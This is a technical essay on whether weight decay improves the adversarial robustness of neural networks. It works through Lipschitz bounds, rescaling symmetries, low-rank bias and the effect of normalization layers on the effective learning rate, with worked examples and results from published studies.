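Convolutional layers complicate the comparison because they apply the same small kernel of weights at every position in the image, while weight decay counts each kernel weight once. A 3×3 kernel with nine entries of 1/3 has a Frobenius norm of 1, yet it triples the brightness of a uniform grey image. The norm of the stored weights can therefore be smaller than the layer's spectral norm. Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, derived a valid bound by multiplying the kernel's norm by the square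 root of the number of output positions, which is 32 for a 32×32 output.

### From the separate layers to the whole network

The product of the spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if each layer's largest output, after the ReLUs have set some coordinates to zero, points in the direction that the next layer stretches most (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*).

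They also analyzed an idealized case in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than all others. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and even the best choice of active units raises their alignment only to $1/\pi\approx0.32$. Each set of ReLUs therefore makes the product of the layers' norms too large by a factor of about 3. For five layers, with four sets of ReLUs between them, the product is at least $\pi^4\approx97$ times too large. The layers of a trained network are not independent, and their stretching is less concentrated in one direction, so Scaman and Virmaux regarded this as the largest correction they could hope for from their method.

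There is no limit to the slack in principle. Liang and Huang proved that a ReLU network can have layers of arbitrarily large norm and a Lipschitz constant of 0. Liang and Huang's proof uses two consecutive diagonal layers with no nonzero position in common, for example

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1000&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1000\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer keeps only the first coordinate, and the second layer multiplies that coordinate by zero. The output is zero for every input, although the product of the spectral norms is one million.

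A network with a constant output is useless as a classifier, but adding a third coordinate fixes this. If the diagonals are $(1000,0,1)$ and $(0,1000,1)$, the network outputs only the positive part of its third input. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and replacing each 1000 with a larger number doesn't change that.

If a network had weights of 1000 that did not affect its output, weight decay would shrink them to zero because they do nothing to lower the loss. This would greatly reduce the penalty without changing the function or its robustness. ReLU networks also have rescaling symmetries, which allow the norm to be reduced without changing the function.

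The product of the layers' spectral norms can also far exceed the Lipschitz constant in networks that were not specially constructed. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with random Gaussian weights, similar to those from which training usually starts. A wide square layer of this kind has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$, so the product over twenty of them is about $10^9$. But if the biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, then up to a fixed constant, the true Lipschitz constant depends on the number of hidden layers $h$ only through a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(eh)}$, which is about 2 for twenty layers.

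Inactive units explain part of the gap in trained networks. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) examined AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two early ImageNet classifiers. For a million random pairs of images, they divided the distance between the networks' features by the distance between the images. When they replaced the ReLUs with functions that pass everything on, the largest ratio rose about 12-fold for AlexNet and more than 20,000-fold for GoogLeNet. Both networks were trained with ReLUs, so the comparison doesn't show how a network trained without them would behave.

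Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so it cannot simply replace the product. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) computes a better upper bound by convex optimization, using the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. For networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, this bound was tighter than Scaman and Virmaux's and came close to $\|W_H\cdots W_1\|_2$, the spectral norm of the matrices multiplied together, which takes the misalignment of the layers into account.

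Fazlyab and colleagues treated the norm of the product of the weight matrices as a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but this does not hold for every ReLU network. For example, $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is 2. Their upper bound does not depend on that lower bound.

### From the whole input space to the neighbourhood of the data

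A global Lipschitz constant measures a network's steepest slope anywhere in input space, even where no input comes near. For example, we could take a robust classifier for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and add a hidden unit that computes $\max(0,x_1-2)$ from the first pixel and connects to one of the logits with a weight of one million. The unit would be inactive for every image and every perturbed image within an ordinary perturbation budget, so robust accuracy would stay the same, but the global Lipschitz constant would now be about a million.

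Liang and Huang proved more generally that if any two inputs from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, then for any $L$, some network classifies every point within $\varepsilon$ of the data correctly and has a Lipschitz constant above $L$. Their proof places the data in the unit cube and makes the function take different values on two boxes outside it. Moving the boxes closer together makes the function between them arbitrarily steep. Liang and Huang cite measurements by Yang and colleagues in which CIFAR-10 met the separation condition for $\varepsilon$ much larger than the usual perturbation budgets. The theorem only establishes that such a network exists, and training may not find it.

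Scaman and Virmaux measured several of the gaps at once. They trained networks with 20 units per layer on 15,000 points in the plane, where a grid search can find the true Lipschitz constant fairly accurately. Their upper bound, SeqLip, accounts for the alignment of each pair of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Largest gradient, grid search | Largest gradient at the data |
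|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 6.77 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.04 |

In the ten-layer network, the product of Frobenius norms is about 380 times the product of spectral norms, which is about 1,100 times the true Lipschitz constant. The true constant is 1.7 times the largest gradient at the data. Depth makes the norms much less informative. Between four and ten layers, the product of Frobenius norms grew more than 11,000-fold, while the true constant grew slightly less than threefold.

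Convolutional networks trained on MNIST showed the same pattern. As depth increased from four to ten layers, the product of spectral norms grew from 174 to 4.5 million, but the largest gradient at the data grew only from 12.6 to 38.3. A search for steeper points in the ten-layer network found a gradient of 107.8, so the network's steepest points are not in the data.

Width has a similar effect on the estimates. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), the exact constant over a square of inputs rose only slightly as the networks widened, while the error of the faster estimation methods kept growing. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared the simplest upper and lower bounds across many architectures and datasets and reported that the lower bound was remarkably faithful.

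For the convolutional layers of AlexNet, Zou and colleagues calculated a product bound of 2,510. The local Lipschitz constants at 500 photographs were between 0.2 and 1.44, and the largest ratio between random pairs of photographs was 0.0073. For GoogLeNet, the product bound was $9.67\times10^{12}$ and the largest pair ratio was 0.048. The pair ratios are a poor guide to adversarial robustness because two random photographs are far apart and their difference rarely points in the most sensitive direction. The local constants are more relevant, but they describe only a very small neighbourhood of each image.

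These measurements also show how far real networks are from the construction with a steep region away from the data. Zou and colleagues compared AlexNet's local constants at 50 photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, with those at 50 images of pure noise. The constants were considerably smaller for the noise, so AlexNet was more sensitive at real images than at inputs unlike its training data, which is the opposite of what a robust network needs. At random initialization, local and global constants differ little. Dirksen and colleagues found that for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the gradient at a single point matches the global constant up to a factor logarithmic in depth.

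### From the gradient to the margin

A small gradient does not make a network robust if the top logit's lead over the runner-up is also small. Dividing all of a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant sets that constant to 1 but leaves the network's decisions and each input's distance to the decision boundary unchanged.

This also weakens one of Liang and Huang's arguments against limiting the global Lipschitz constant. They pointed out that no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can closely fit $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches −4. But a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, which it can do however small the scores are. The limit becomes restrictive when the training loss also requires the correct class to lead by a large margin, as cross-entropy does.

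Weight decay can shrink the top logit's lead and its input gradient together. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 0.9 multiplies all logits and their input gradients by $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. The bound on the Lipschitz constant falls by 65%, but, as in a linear model, every input stays the same distance from the decision boundary.

The random networks of Dirksen and colleagues illustrate that the absolute size of the gradient is a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary. Each hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average, so the output score for an input $x$ is typically about as large as $\|x\|_2$. The gradient has an $\ell_2$ length of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. If the gradient stays roughly constant near $x$, a perturbation about $1/\sqrt d$ times as long as $x$ is typically enough to change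 the sign of the score. This is around 2% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 image, and shrinking all the weights would not change that percentage.

AlexNet was about as fragile. Zou and colleagues perturbed 50 photographs along the direction in which the convolutional features change fastest, and perturbations with a relative size on the order of 1% changed the predicted label. They also tried 1,000 random directions per image, most of which were less effective. The local Lipschitz constants of around 1 were large enough for adversarial examples to exist, even though they were far smaller than the product bound, which was in the thousands.

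### When a small bound is enough

The constructions above prove that a network can be robust without small weight norms. But a small enough norm certifies robustness against every attack within the perturbation budget, including attacks not yet invented. Measuring robust accuracy cannot give that guarantee.

The certified radius is the lower bound $m(x)/K$ on the margin, where $K$ can be $\sqrt2$ times any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logits. Fazlyab and colleagues used their tighter Lipschitz bound to guarantee useful distances for test images on small MNIST networks. The networks with these guarantees were trained against perturbations, either with PGD or by minimizing a provable bound on the worst-case loss. Both methods produced lower Lipschitz bounds than standard training, but test accuracy fell sharply when the perturbation budget used in training was too large for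 the network.

The product of spectral norms gives a much weaker certificate for an ordinary network. Suppose Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network has a lead of 10 on some image, so the correct class is about 22,000 times as probable as its closest rival. The product of the network's spectral norms is 4.5 million, which certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of only 0.0000016. If the true Lipschitz constant were 107.8, the steepest gradient their search found, the certified radius would be 0.066, about 40,000 times larger.

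To certify a radius of 0.1 with the lead still at 10, the product would have to fall to about 71, so each of the ten layers would need a spectral norm about a third of its present size. Scaling the existing weights down to a third in every layer would reduce the lead by roughly the same factor as the bound, about 64,000, and leave the certified radius about the same. The network would need different weights that separate the classes just as well with much smaller norms.

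Weight decay faces a further obstacle because it acts on Frobenius norms. In the ten-layer network from the table, the average layer has a Frobenius norm of about 4.9. That average would have to fall to about 1.3 for the product of the norms to match the network's existing Lipschitz constant of 17.1. Weight decay would thus need to make the sum of squared weights roughly 13 times smaller to guarantee the smoothness the network already had. Small norms therefore guarantee robustness only if they are far below those of ordinary trained networks and the lead does not shrink with them.

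## How do rescaling symmetries and depth weaken the penalty?

A ReLU network can compute the same function with weights of very different sizes, so the weight-decay penalty depends partly on how scale is divided among the layers, which does not affect robustness. Training with weight decay gradually removes the excess penalty caused by an uneven division, and the remaining penalty depends only on the function. In a two-layer network, this remaining penalty limits sensitivity to the input much as weight decay does in a linear model. In deeper networks, it rises very slowly as sensitivity grows.

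### Two symmetries

An activation function $\phi$ is positively homogeneous if $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for every $c\ge0$. The ReLU has this property, and so do max pooling and average pooling. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) use it in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* to move scale between layers. If we multiply the weights and biases of one hidden layer by $c>0$, this multiplies its outputs by $c$, and dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ cancels the change. With $c=1000$, the hidden layer contributes a million times as much to the penalty as before, yet every logit, input gradient and input-space margin stays the same. The same rescaling works for a single hidden unit.

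The other symmetry changes the network's outputs but not its decisions. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by $c$ multiplies every logit by $c$, which leaves every input as far from the decision boundary as before. Shrinking the last layer can therefore lower the penalty without making the network more robust, although the training loss limits how far the layer can shrink.

### The smallest penalty over all rescalings

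Suppose we rescale the layers of a bias-free network by positive factors $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_H$ whose product is 1, so that the function stays the same. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, which gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma_k^2\|W_k\|_F^2\;\ge\;H\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{H}\gamma_k^2\|W_k\|_F^2\Big)^{1/H}=H\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{H}\|W_k\|_F^2\Big)^{1/H}.$$

The two sides are equal when all the rescaled layers have the same norm, and we can always choose factors that make the norms equal. For example, three layers with Frobenius norms of 1, 4 and 16 have a penalty of $1+16+256=273$. Rescaling each layer to a norm of 4 preserves the function and reduces the penalty to 48.

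*Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting Invariant Regularizations* (Liu, Cui and Chan, 2020) derives the same minimum and argues that it makes weight decay ineffective in deep networks. Doubling one layer's norm doubles the product of the norms but multiplies the smallest penalty by only $2^{2/H}$. The paper gives this factor as $2^{1/H}$, which is correct for the square root of the penalty. The table starts from a balanced network and doubles one layer's norm.

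| Layers | Penalty multiplied by, before rebalancing | Penalty multiplied by, after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

Much of the weakening comes from depth alone, not the rescaling symmetry. If fifty layers contribute equally to a squared-norm penalty, doubling one layer's weights quadruples that layer's contribution but raises the total by only 6%, even without rebalancing.

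Training responds to the amount that doubling a layer's weights adds to the rebalanced penalty, and depth barely reduces that amount. If each layer starts with a squared norm of 1, doubling one layer's weights adds 2 in a two-layer network, 1.49 with ten layers and 1.41 with fifty. Liu and colleagues conclude that the doubling adds almost nothing in a very deep network, but this is true only as a fraction of the total penalty.

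Depth matters much more when the product of the norms grows a lot. If the product rises from 1 to one million, the smallest penalty rises from 2 to 2,000,000 with two layers, from 10 to 158 with ten, and from 50 to 87 with fifty. In a deep network the penalty grows roughly with the logarithm of the product. The damage from an attack on a linear model grows in direct proportion to the norm of the weights, which is much faster than this nearly logarithmic growth.

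### Why the symmetry does not void the penalty

Weight decay would be meaningless if training could end at an arbitrary rescaling, but it cannot. In a network without biases, the logits are homogeneous of degree one in each layer's matrix, so enlarging any one layer by 1% has the same effect on them as enlarging any other by 1%. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the gradient of the average loss therefore has the same dot product with $W_k$ for every $k$. When training reaches a point where the gradient of the full objective is zero, the loss and the penalty must balance in each layer:

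$$2\lambda\|W_k\|_F^2=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z(x_i)\cdot\nabla_z L_i .$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The right-hand side does not depend on $k$, so all layers have the same norm, which is the condition for the smallest penalty.

The layers also approach this balance before training converges. With small steps of plain gradient descent, the loss changes every layer's squared norm by the same amount, while weight decay shrinks larger squared norms more. At a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.0005$, the difference between two layers' squared norms halves about every 3,500 steps.

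Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, expresses the result as a penalty on functions. Let the representation cost $R(f)$ be the smallest sum of squared weights with which the network can compute $f$. Then

$$\min_\theta\big[C(f_\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2\big]=\min_f\big[C(f)+\lambda R(f)\big]$$

for any training loss $C$ that depends only on the function. $R(f)$ does not change when we rescale the layers. Whether weight decay makes a network robust thus depends on which functions have a low representation cost.

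### Two layers

The representation cost of a two-layer network is closely related to its Lipschitz constant. Consider one score, $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x)$, where hidden unit $j$ has input weights $u_j$ and output weight $v_j$. We can rescale each unit separately, and $a^2+b^2\ge2|ab|$ for any two numbers, so

$$\sum_j\big(\|u_j\|_2^2+v_j^2\big)\;\ge\;2\sum_j|v_j|\,\|u_j\|_2 .$$

Equality holds when each unit's output weight has the same magnitude as the norm of its input weights. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that $R(f)$ is twice the smallest value of the sum on the right over all networks that compute $f$. The sum is a kind of path norm, because it multiplies the sizes of the weights along the paths from the input to the output.

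The input gradient of $f$ is the sum of $v_ju_j$ over the active units. Its $\ell_2$ length is therefore at most $\sum_j|v_j|\,\|u_j\|_2$, so half the representation cost is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. The objective penalizes this bound linearly, just as the robust support vector machine penalizes the norm of $w$, so weight decay plays nearly the same role here as in a linear model.

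The path norm can still overestimate sensitivity to $\ell_2$ perturbations. Suppose each of 100 hidden units reads a different pixel and all weights are 1. The path norm is then 100, but the gradient with every unit active has an $\ell_2$ length of only 10. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the relevant sum is instead $\sum_j|v_j|\,\|u_j\|_1$, which can be larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$ for $d$ inputs. In this example it equals 100, which is also the exact Lipschitz constant for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

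*Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (Latorre, Rolland and colleagues, 2020) penalizes this $\ell_1$ version directly. It proves that the path norm bounds the $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network whose activation is differentiable with a slope between 0 and 1, and that this bound is never larger than the product of the layers' matching norms. For example, take two hidden units whose input weights have $\ell_1$ norms of 100 and 1 and whose output weights are 0.01 and 1. The path norm is 2, while the product bound is $100\times1.01=101$ because it multiplies both output weights by the largest input norm. Rescaling a unit can change the product bound but not the path norm. In the paper's experiments, the path-norm penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than an L1 penalty or constraints on the separate layers.

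For deeper networks, *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes the path norm as the smallest product of layer norms over all rescalings of the units, where each layer's norm is the largest norm among its units. But weight decay in these networks does not reduce to a path norm.

### Depth and low rank

A deep linear network makes the effect of depth easiest to see. If it computes $x\mapsto Ax$ and $A$ has singular values $s_1,s_2,\dots$, its representation cost is

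$$R(A)=H\sum_i s_i^{2/H}.$$

With two layers, $R(A)$ is twice the sum of the singular values. As $H$ grows, $s_i^{2/H}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value, so $R(A)/H$ approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of $A$. The next table compares a map that stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and sends all others to zero with a map that leaves lengths unchanged along ten directions.

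| Layers | Cost with one singular value of 100 | Cost with ten singular values of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 50 | 60 | 500 |

The first map has a Lipschitz constant of 100 and the second has a constant of 1. Weight decay favours the second, less sensitive map in a two-layer network, but it favours the first in networks with more than four layers.

Jacot extended the rank result to nonlinear networks, using two definitions of rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of the matrix of derivatives $J(x)$ at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest $k$ for which the function can pass all its information through $k$ numbers. As the depth of a sufficiently wide network goes to infinity, $R(f)/H$ ends up between these two ranks. The upper limit comes from constructing a network whose first few layers compress the input to $k$ numbers, whose middle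 layers copy those numbers, and whose last few layers compute the output from them. Each copying layer adds $k$ to the penalty, and in a deep enough network these layers account for almost all of it.

For a binary classifier with a single score, both ranks equal 1 whenever the score isn't constant, because the score is one number. In the limit, $R(f)/H$ is therefore 1 whether the score is nearly flat or extremely steep, so a preference for low rank doesn't favor the flatter score.

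At finite depth, the representation cost does limit the gradient, but only weakly. Jacot proved that at any input where $f$ is differentiable,

$$\sum_i s_i(J(x))^{2/H}\le\frac{R(f)}{H}.$$

For two layers, this again limits the gradient to half the representation cost. For fifty layers with an average squared norm of 1.5, it allows a singular value of up to $1.5^{25}$, or about 25,000.

Low rank can even require a steep function. Suppose the correct outputs vary in $k$ dimensions, with $k>1$, but the network has a bottleneck of one number. Its outputs then lie on a curve that must pass through the output of every training example. Along the straight line between the inputs at the two ends of the curve, the function must run through all the other outputs, so its derivative must be large somewhere on that line. Jacot showed that this derivative grows at least in proportion to $N^{1-1/k}$ for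 $N$ training examples. With $k=2$ and 10,000 examples, that factor is 100. The corresponding lower bound on $R(f)/H$ grows only as $N^{(2/H)(1-1/k)}$, which is a factor of 1.2 in the same example with fifty layers.

Gradient descent may never find such extreme solutions. Jacot did not observe it converging to too low a rank, even in very deep networks, and suggests that functions with such large derivatives lie in narrow minima that training tends to avoid. In one experiment, a 13-layer network learned a function of rank 4, and its middle layers had a rank of about 4. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) also derives a correction for finite depth, which adds a weaker preference for regular functions. This correction bounds the product of the nonzero singular values of $J(x)$, but one of them can still be large if another is small, as with 100 and 0.01, whose product is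 1.

The preference for low rank extends beyond idealized networks. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) predicts that stronger weight decay, higher learning rates or smaller batches lower the rank of the weight matrices, and that the effect requires weight decay. The analysis covers convolutional layers and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) examined very deep networks, including pretrained language models, and found that its observations changed only mildly when networks were not exactly homogeneous or fully converged. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) proved that, in networks with added linear layers, the functions with the lowest representation cost vary mostly along a few input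 directions, and along fewer as more linear layers are added.

Most random noise barely changes such a function's output, but an attack can still change it a lot. If a score has a gradient of length 100 on a CIFAR-10 image, random noise of $\ell_2$ length 0.1 typically changes it by about 0.18, while a perturbation of the same length along the gradient changes it by 10. Reducing the number of sensitive directions helps against this attack only if the remaining ones also become less sensitive.

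### Weight decay as a softmax temperature

Weight decay also affects how confident the predictions are. Softmax turns logits into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. In a bias-free ReLU network with $H$ layers, multiplying every layer's weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^H$, which Galloway and colleagues point out is the same as setting the temperature to $c^{-H}$. Shrinking the weights therefore raises the temperature and makes the predictions less confident.

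A small change to each layer has a large effect in a deep network. Suppose a 28-layer classifier with two classes gives the correct class a logit lead of 10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995%. Shrinking every layer by 5% multiplies the lead by $0.95^{28}\approx0.24$. The probability falls to about 91.5%, and the cross-entropy loss on this example rises almost 2,000-fold, from 0.000045 to 0.089.

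The example's margin stays the same, but its higher loss can influence later training. Tanay and Griffin explained that in a linear model, the greater influence of correctly classified examples can increase the margins. A deep network has many other ways to enlarge the lead on its training examples, and some of them also increase the input gradient.

Galloway and colleagues describe adversarial training in similar terms. For a small $\ell_2$ perturbation, it lowers the probability of the correct class by about $\varepsilon$ times the length of that probability's gradient with respect to the input. Two examples with the same logits but different gradients therefore produce different losses under adversarial training, whereas a temperature affects both in the same way.

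### Removing the symmetry

If the freedom to move scale between layers were the main reason that weight decay fails, a penalty unaffected by such moves should make networks much more robust. Liu and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind, which in its basic form is

$$\lambda_e\prod_{k}\|W_k\|_F^2+\lambda_c\sum_k\frac{\|W_k\|_1}{\|W_k\|_F},$$

where $\|W_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first term penalizes the product of the layer norms directly. The second favours layers in which a few large weights hold most of the norm.

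The experiments used a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, because batch normalization would have made the network insensitive to the scale of its weights. One variant combined the new penalty with convex aggregation, in which each residual block outputs a weighted average of its input and its computed features instead of their sum. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

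| Training | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.01 | Robust accuracy at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | weight decay | 92.2% | 21.3% | 2.0% |
| standard | invariant | 92.5% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| standard | invariant, with convex aggregation | 89.1% | 30.9% | 12.4% |
| adversarial | weight decay | 89.4% | 72.6% | 41.0% |

The invariant penalty alone gained one percentage point at the larger budget and lost more than four at the smaller one. The variant with convex aggregation gained ten points at the larger budget, but it changed the architecture as well as the penalty. Convex aggregation cannot be the whole cause, because a network that combined it with nearly orthogonal weight matrices scored only 1.0% at 0.03. The best result without adversarial training was still far below the 41.0% from adversarial training with ordinary weight decay, even though that training used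 perturbations of only 0.01. In a VGG16 network, which has no residual connections, the gain was also small, from 13.1% to 16.2% at 0.03.

Liu and colleagues also tested the network with convex aggregation after removing each penalty term in turn. The product term helped against the one-step attack, and the sparsity term helped against PGD. This fits poorly with the symmetry explanation, since the product term is the one meant to control the overall scale, which weight decay fails to do.

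The gradient of the product term for layer $k$ is $2\lambda_eW_k\prod_{j\ne k}\|W_j\|_F^2$. In a balanced network, the product in this expression is the same for every layer, so the term shrinks the weights exactly as weight decay would with some other coefficient. Liu and colleagues tried only one strength of weight decay, 0.0001, so their comparison cannot separate the benefit of invariance from that of a stronger penalty.

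The attack was weak by current standards. Liu and colleagues used only ten steps of PGD and did not run an ensemble of attacks or one designed to withstand changes in logit scale. When they replaced cross-entropy with a different training loss, the same architecture with weight decay and standard training appeared to be 60.5% robust at 0.03, well above their adversarially trained network. Such a large gain without adversarial training suggests that the attack was failing, and the 12.4% may be too high for the same reason.

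## What does weight decay do in a network with normalization layers?

A normalization layer cancels the scale of the weights that feed into it, so in a network with such layers, weight decay can shrink most of the weights without making the function any smoother. It does affect how fast training changes the direction of the weights, so it acts much like a learning-rate setting.

### Weights whose size does not matter

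Batch normalization, a common kind in image classifiers, standardizes the input to each hidden unit. If a unit has weights $w$ and receives activations $x$, the layer replaces $h=w\cdot x$ with

$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h$ over a batch of training examples, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and shift. At test time the network uses fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ saved from training. Multiplying $w$ by $a>0$ multiplies $h$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $a$, so the fraction stays the same. Layer normalization computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over all the units in a layer for a single input, so it cancels only a factor common to the layer's whole weight matrix.

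In both cases the weights are scale-invariant: the network computes the same function with $W$ and with $aW$. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what this means for the penalty:

$$L(aW)+\lambda\|aW\|_F^2=L(W)+\lambda a^2\|W\|_F^2 .$$

Setting $a=0.01$ cuts the penalty 10,000-fold but leaves every logit, input gradient and input-space margin unchanged. In an unnormalized network, moving scale between layers can only reduce the penalty to some minimum above zero. The penalty on scale-invariant weights can be brought arbitrarily close to zero without changing the function, so it doesn't favor a smooth function over a steep one.

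A normalized unit can still be very sensitive to its input. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and the activations vary along its direction with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Dividing by $\sigma$ then makes any change in that direction 100 times larger, before the gain is applied. Halving $w$ also halves $\sigma$, so the unit still amplifies the change by a factor of 100.

### Shrinkage against growth

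Scale invariance also determines how the gradient behaves. Since $L(aW)=L(W)$ for every $a$, the loss doesn't change as the weights grow or shrink along their own direction. Differentiating with respect to $a$ at $a=1$, and with respect to $W$, gives

$$W\cdot\nabla L(W)=0,\qquad \nabla L(aW)=\frac1a\nabla L(W).$$

The gradient is orthogonal to the weights, and it doubles when the weights halve.

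Papers on this subject usually write a training step as $w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)w_t-\eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. This section does the same, so its $\lambda$ is twice the coefficient of the squared-norm penalty used earlier. Because $g_t$ is orthogonal to $w_t$, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

The gradient step always lengthens the weights and decay always shortens them. Let $G$ be the size the gradient would have if the weights had length 1, so that $\|g_t\|=G/\|w_t\|$. When $\eta\lambda$ is small, growth and shrinkage cancel at

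$$2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2=\frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w\|^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|w\|^4=\frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Each step then turns the weights by an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|}=\frac{\eta G}{\|w\|^2}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The gradient size $G$ cancels. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the weights turn by 0.01 radian per step, or a little over half a degree. The effective learning rate, $\eta/\|w\|^2$, is the learning rate that would turn weights of norm 1 by the same angle. Raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold reduces the norm by a factor of only $100^{1/4}\approx3.2$, but it raises the effective learning rate tenfold and the angle per step to 0.1 radian.

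van Laarhoven derived the fourth-root law for the norm. He printed the resulting effective learning rate as proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but his own formulas give $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, and his experiments agree with the latter. In a small batch-normalized network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the choice of $\lambda$ almost stopped mattering, except at large values.

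*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) extended the analysis to other optimizers, treating training as a random walk dominated by gradient noise. Momentum of $\alpha$ changes the angle to $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda/(1+\alpha)}$, which is 0.0073 radian in the example above when $\alpha=0.9$. For AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, the angle is also proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, but the norm is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. A hundredfold increase in $\lambda$ therefore makes the weights ten times smaller. The angles measured in the scale-invariant layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and of a small GPT-2 language model with extra weight normalization closely matched the predictions.

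The balance takes time to develop. Near equilibrium, plain gradient descent with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$ needs about 3,500 steps to halve a deviation in the squared norm. In one translation model that Kosson and colleagues trained, the weights never reached equilibrium because decay was too weak. Weights can also leave equilibrium late in training, when the learning rate drops faster than they can shrink to match it.

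### Getting the benefit without small weights

If weight decay helps through the effective learning rate, controlling that rate another way should give the same benefit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested this with a batch-normalized ResNet32 on CIFAR-100, where weight decay raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs. The researchers then trained without decay but, after every epoch, rescaled each layer's weights to the norm they had at that point in the run with decay. This closed almost the entire accuracy gap, even though rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, only the size of later updates relative to the weights.

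Kosson and colleagues kept the length of each weight vector constant throughout training and rotated the vector by the predicted equilibrium angle at each step. A ResNet-20 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for AdamW with weight decay and 91.1% for AdamW without it. The gain over training without decay evidently did not require small weights.

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different mechanism for image classifiers, partly because the argument from scale invariance does not cover every architecture. In their account, limiting the weight norm keeps the cross-entropy loss from falling to zero, so gradient noise persists and steers training towards solutions that generalize better. But the final norm predicted test error poorly. Several ResNet18 runs on CIFAR-10 ended with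 the same weight norm and training loss but different test errors, depending on the learning rate used earlier. On Tiny-ImageNet, settings with the same product $\eta\lambda$ of learning rate and weight decay coefficient had similar test errors.

This proposal predicts that decay and noise together reduce the norm of a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. This could easily be mistaken for evidence about robustness, but an attacker exploits the derivatives with respect to the input, which do not necessarily shrink when those with respect to the weights do.

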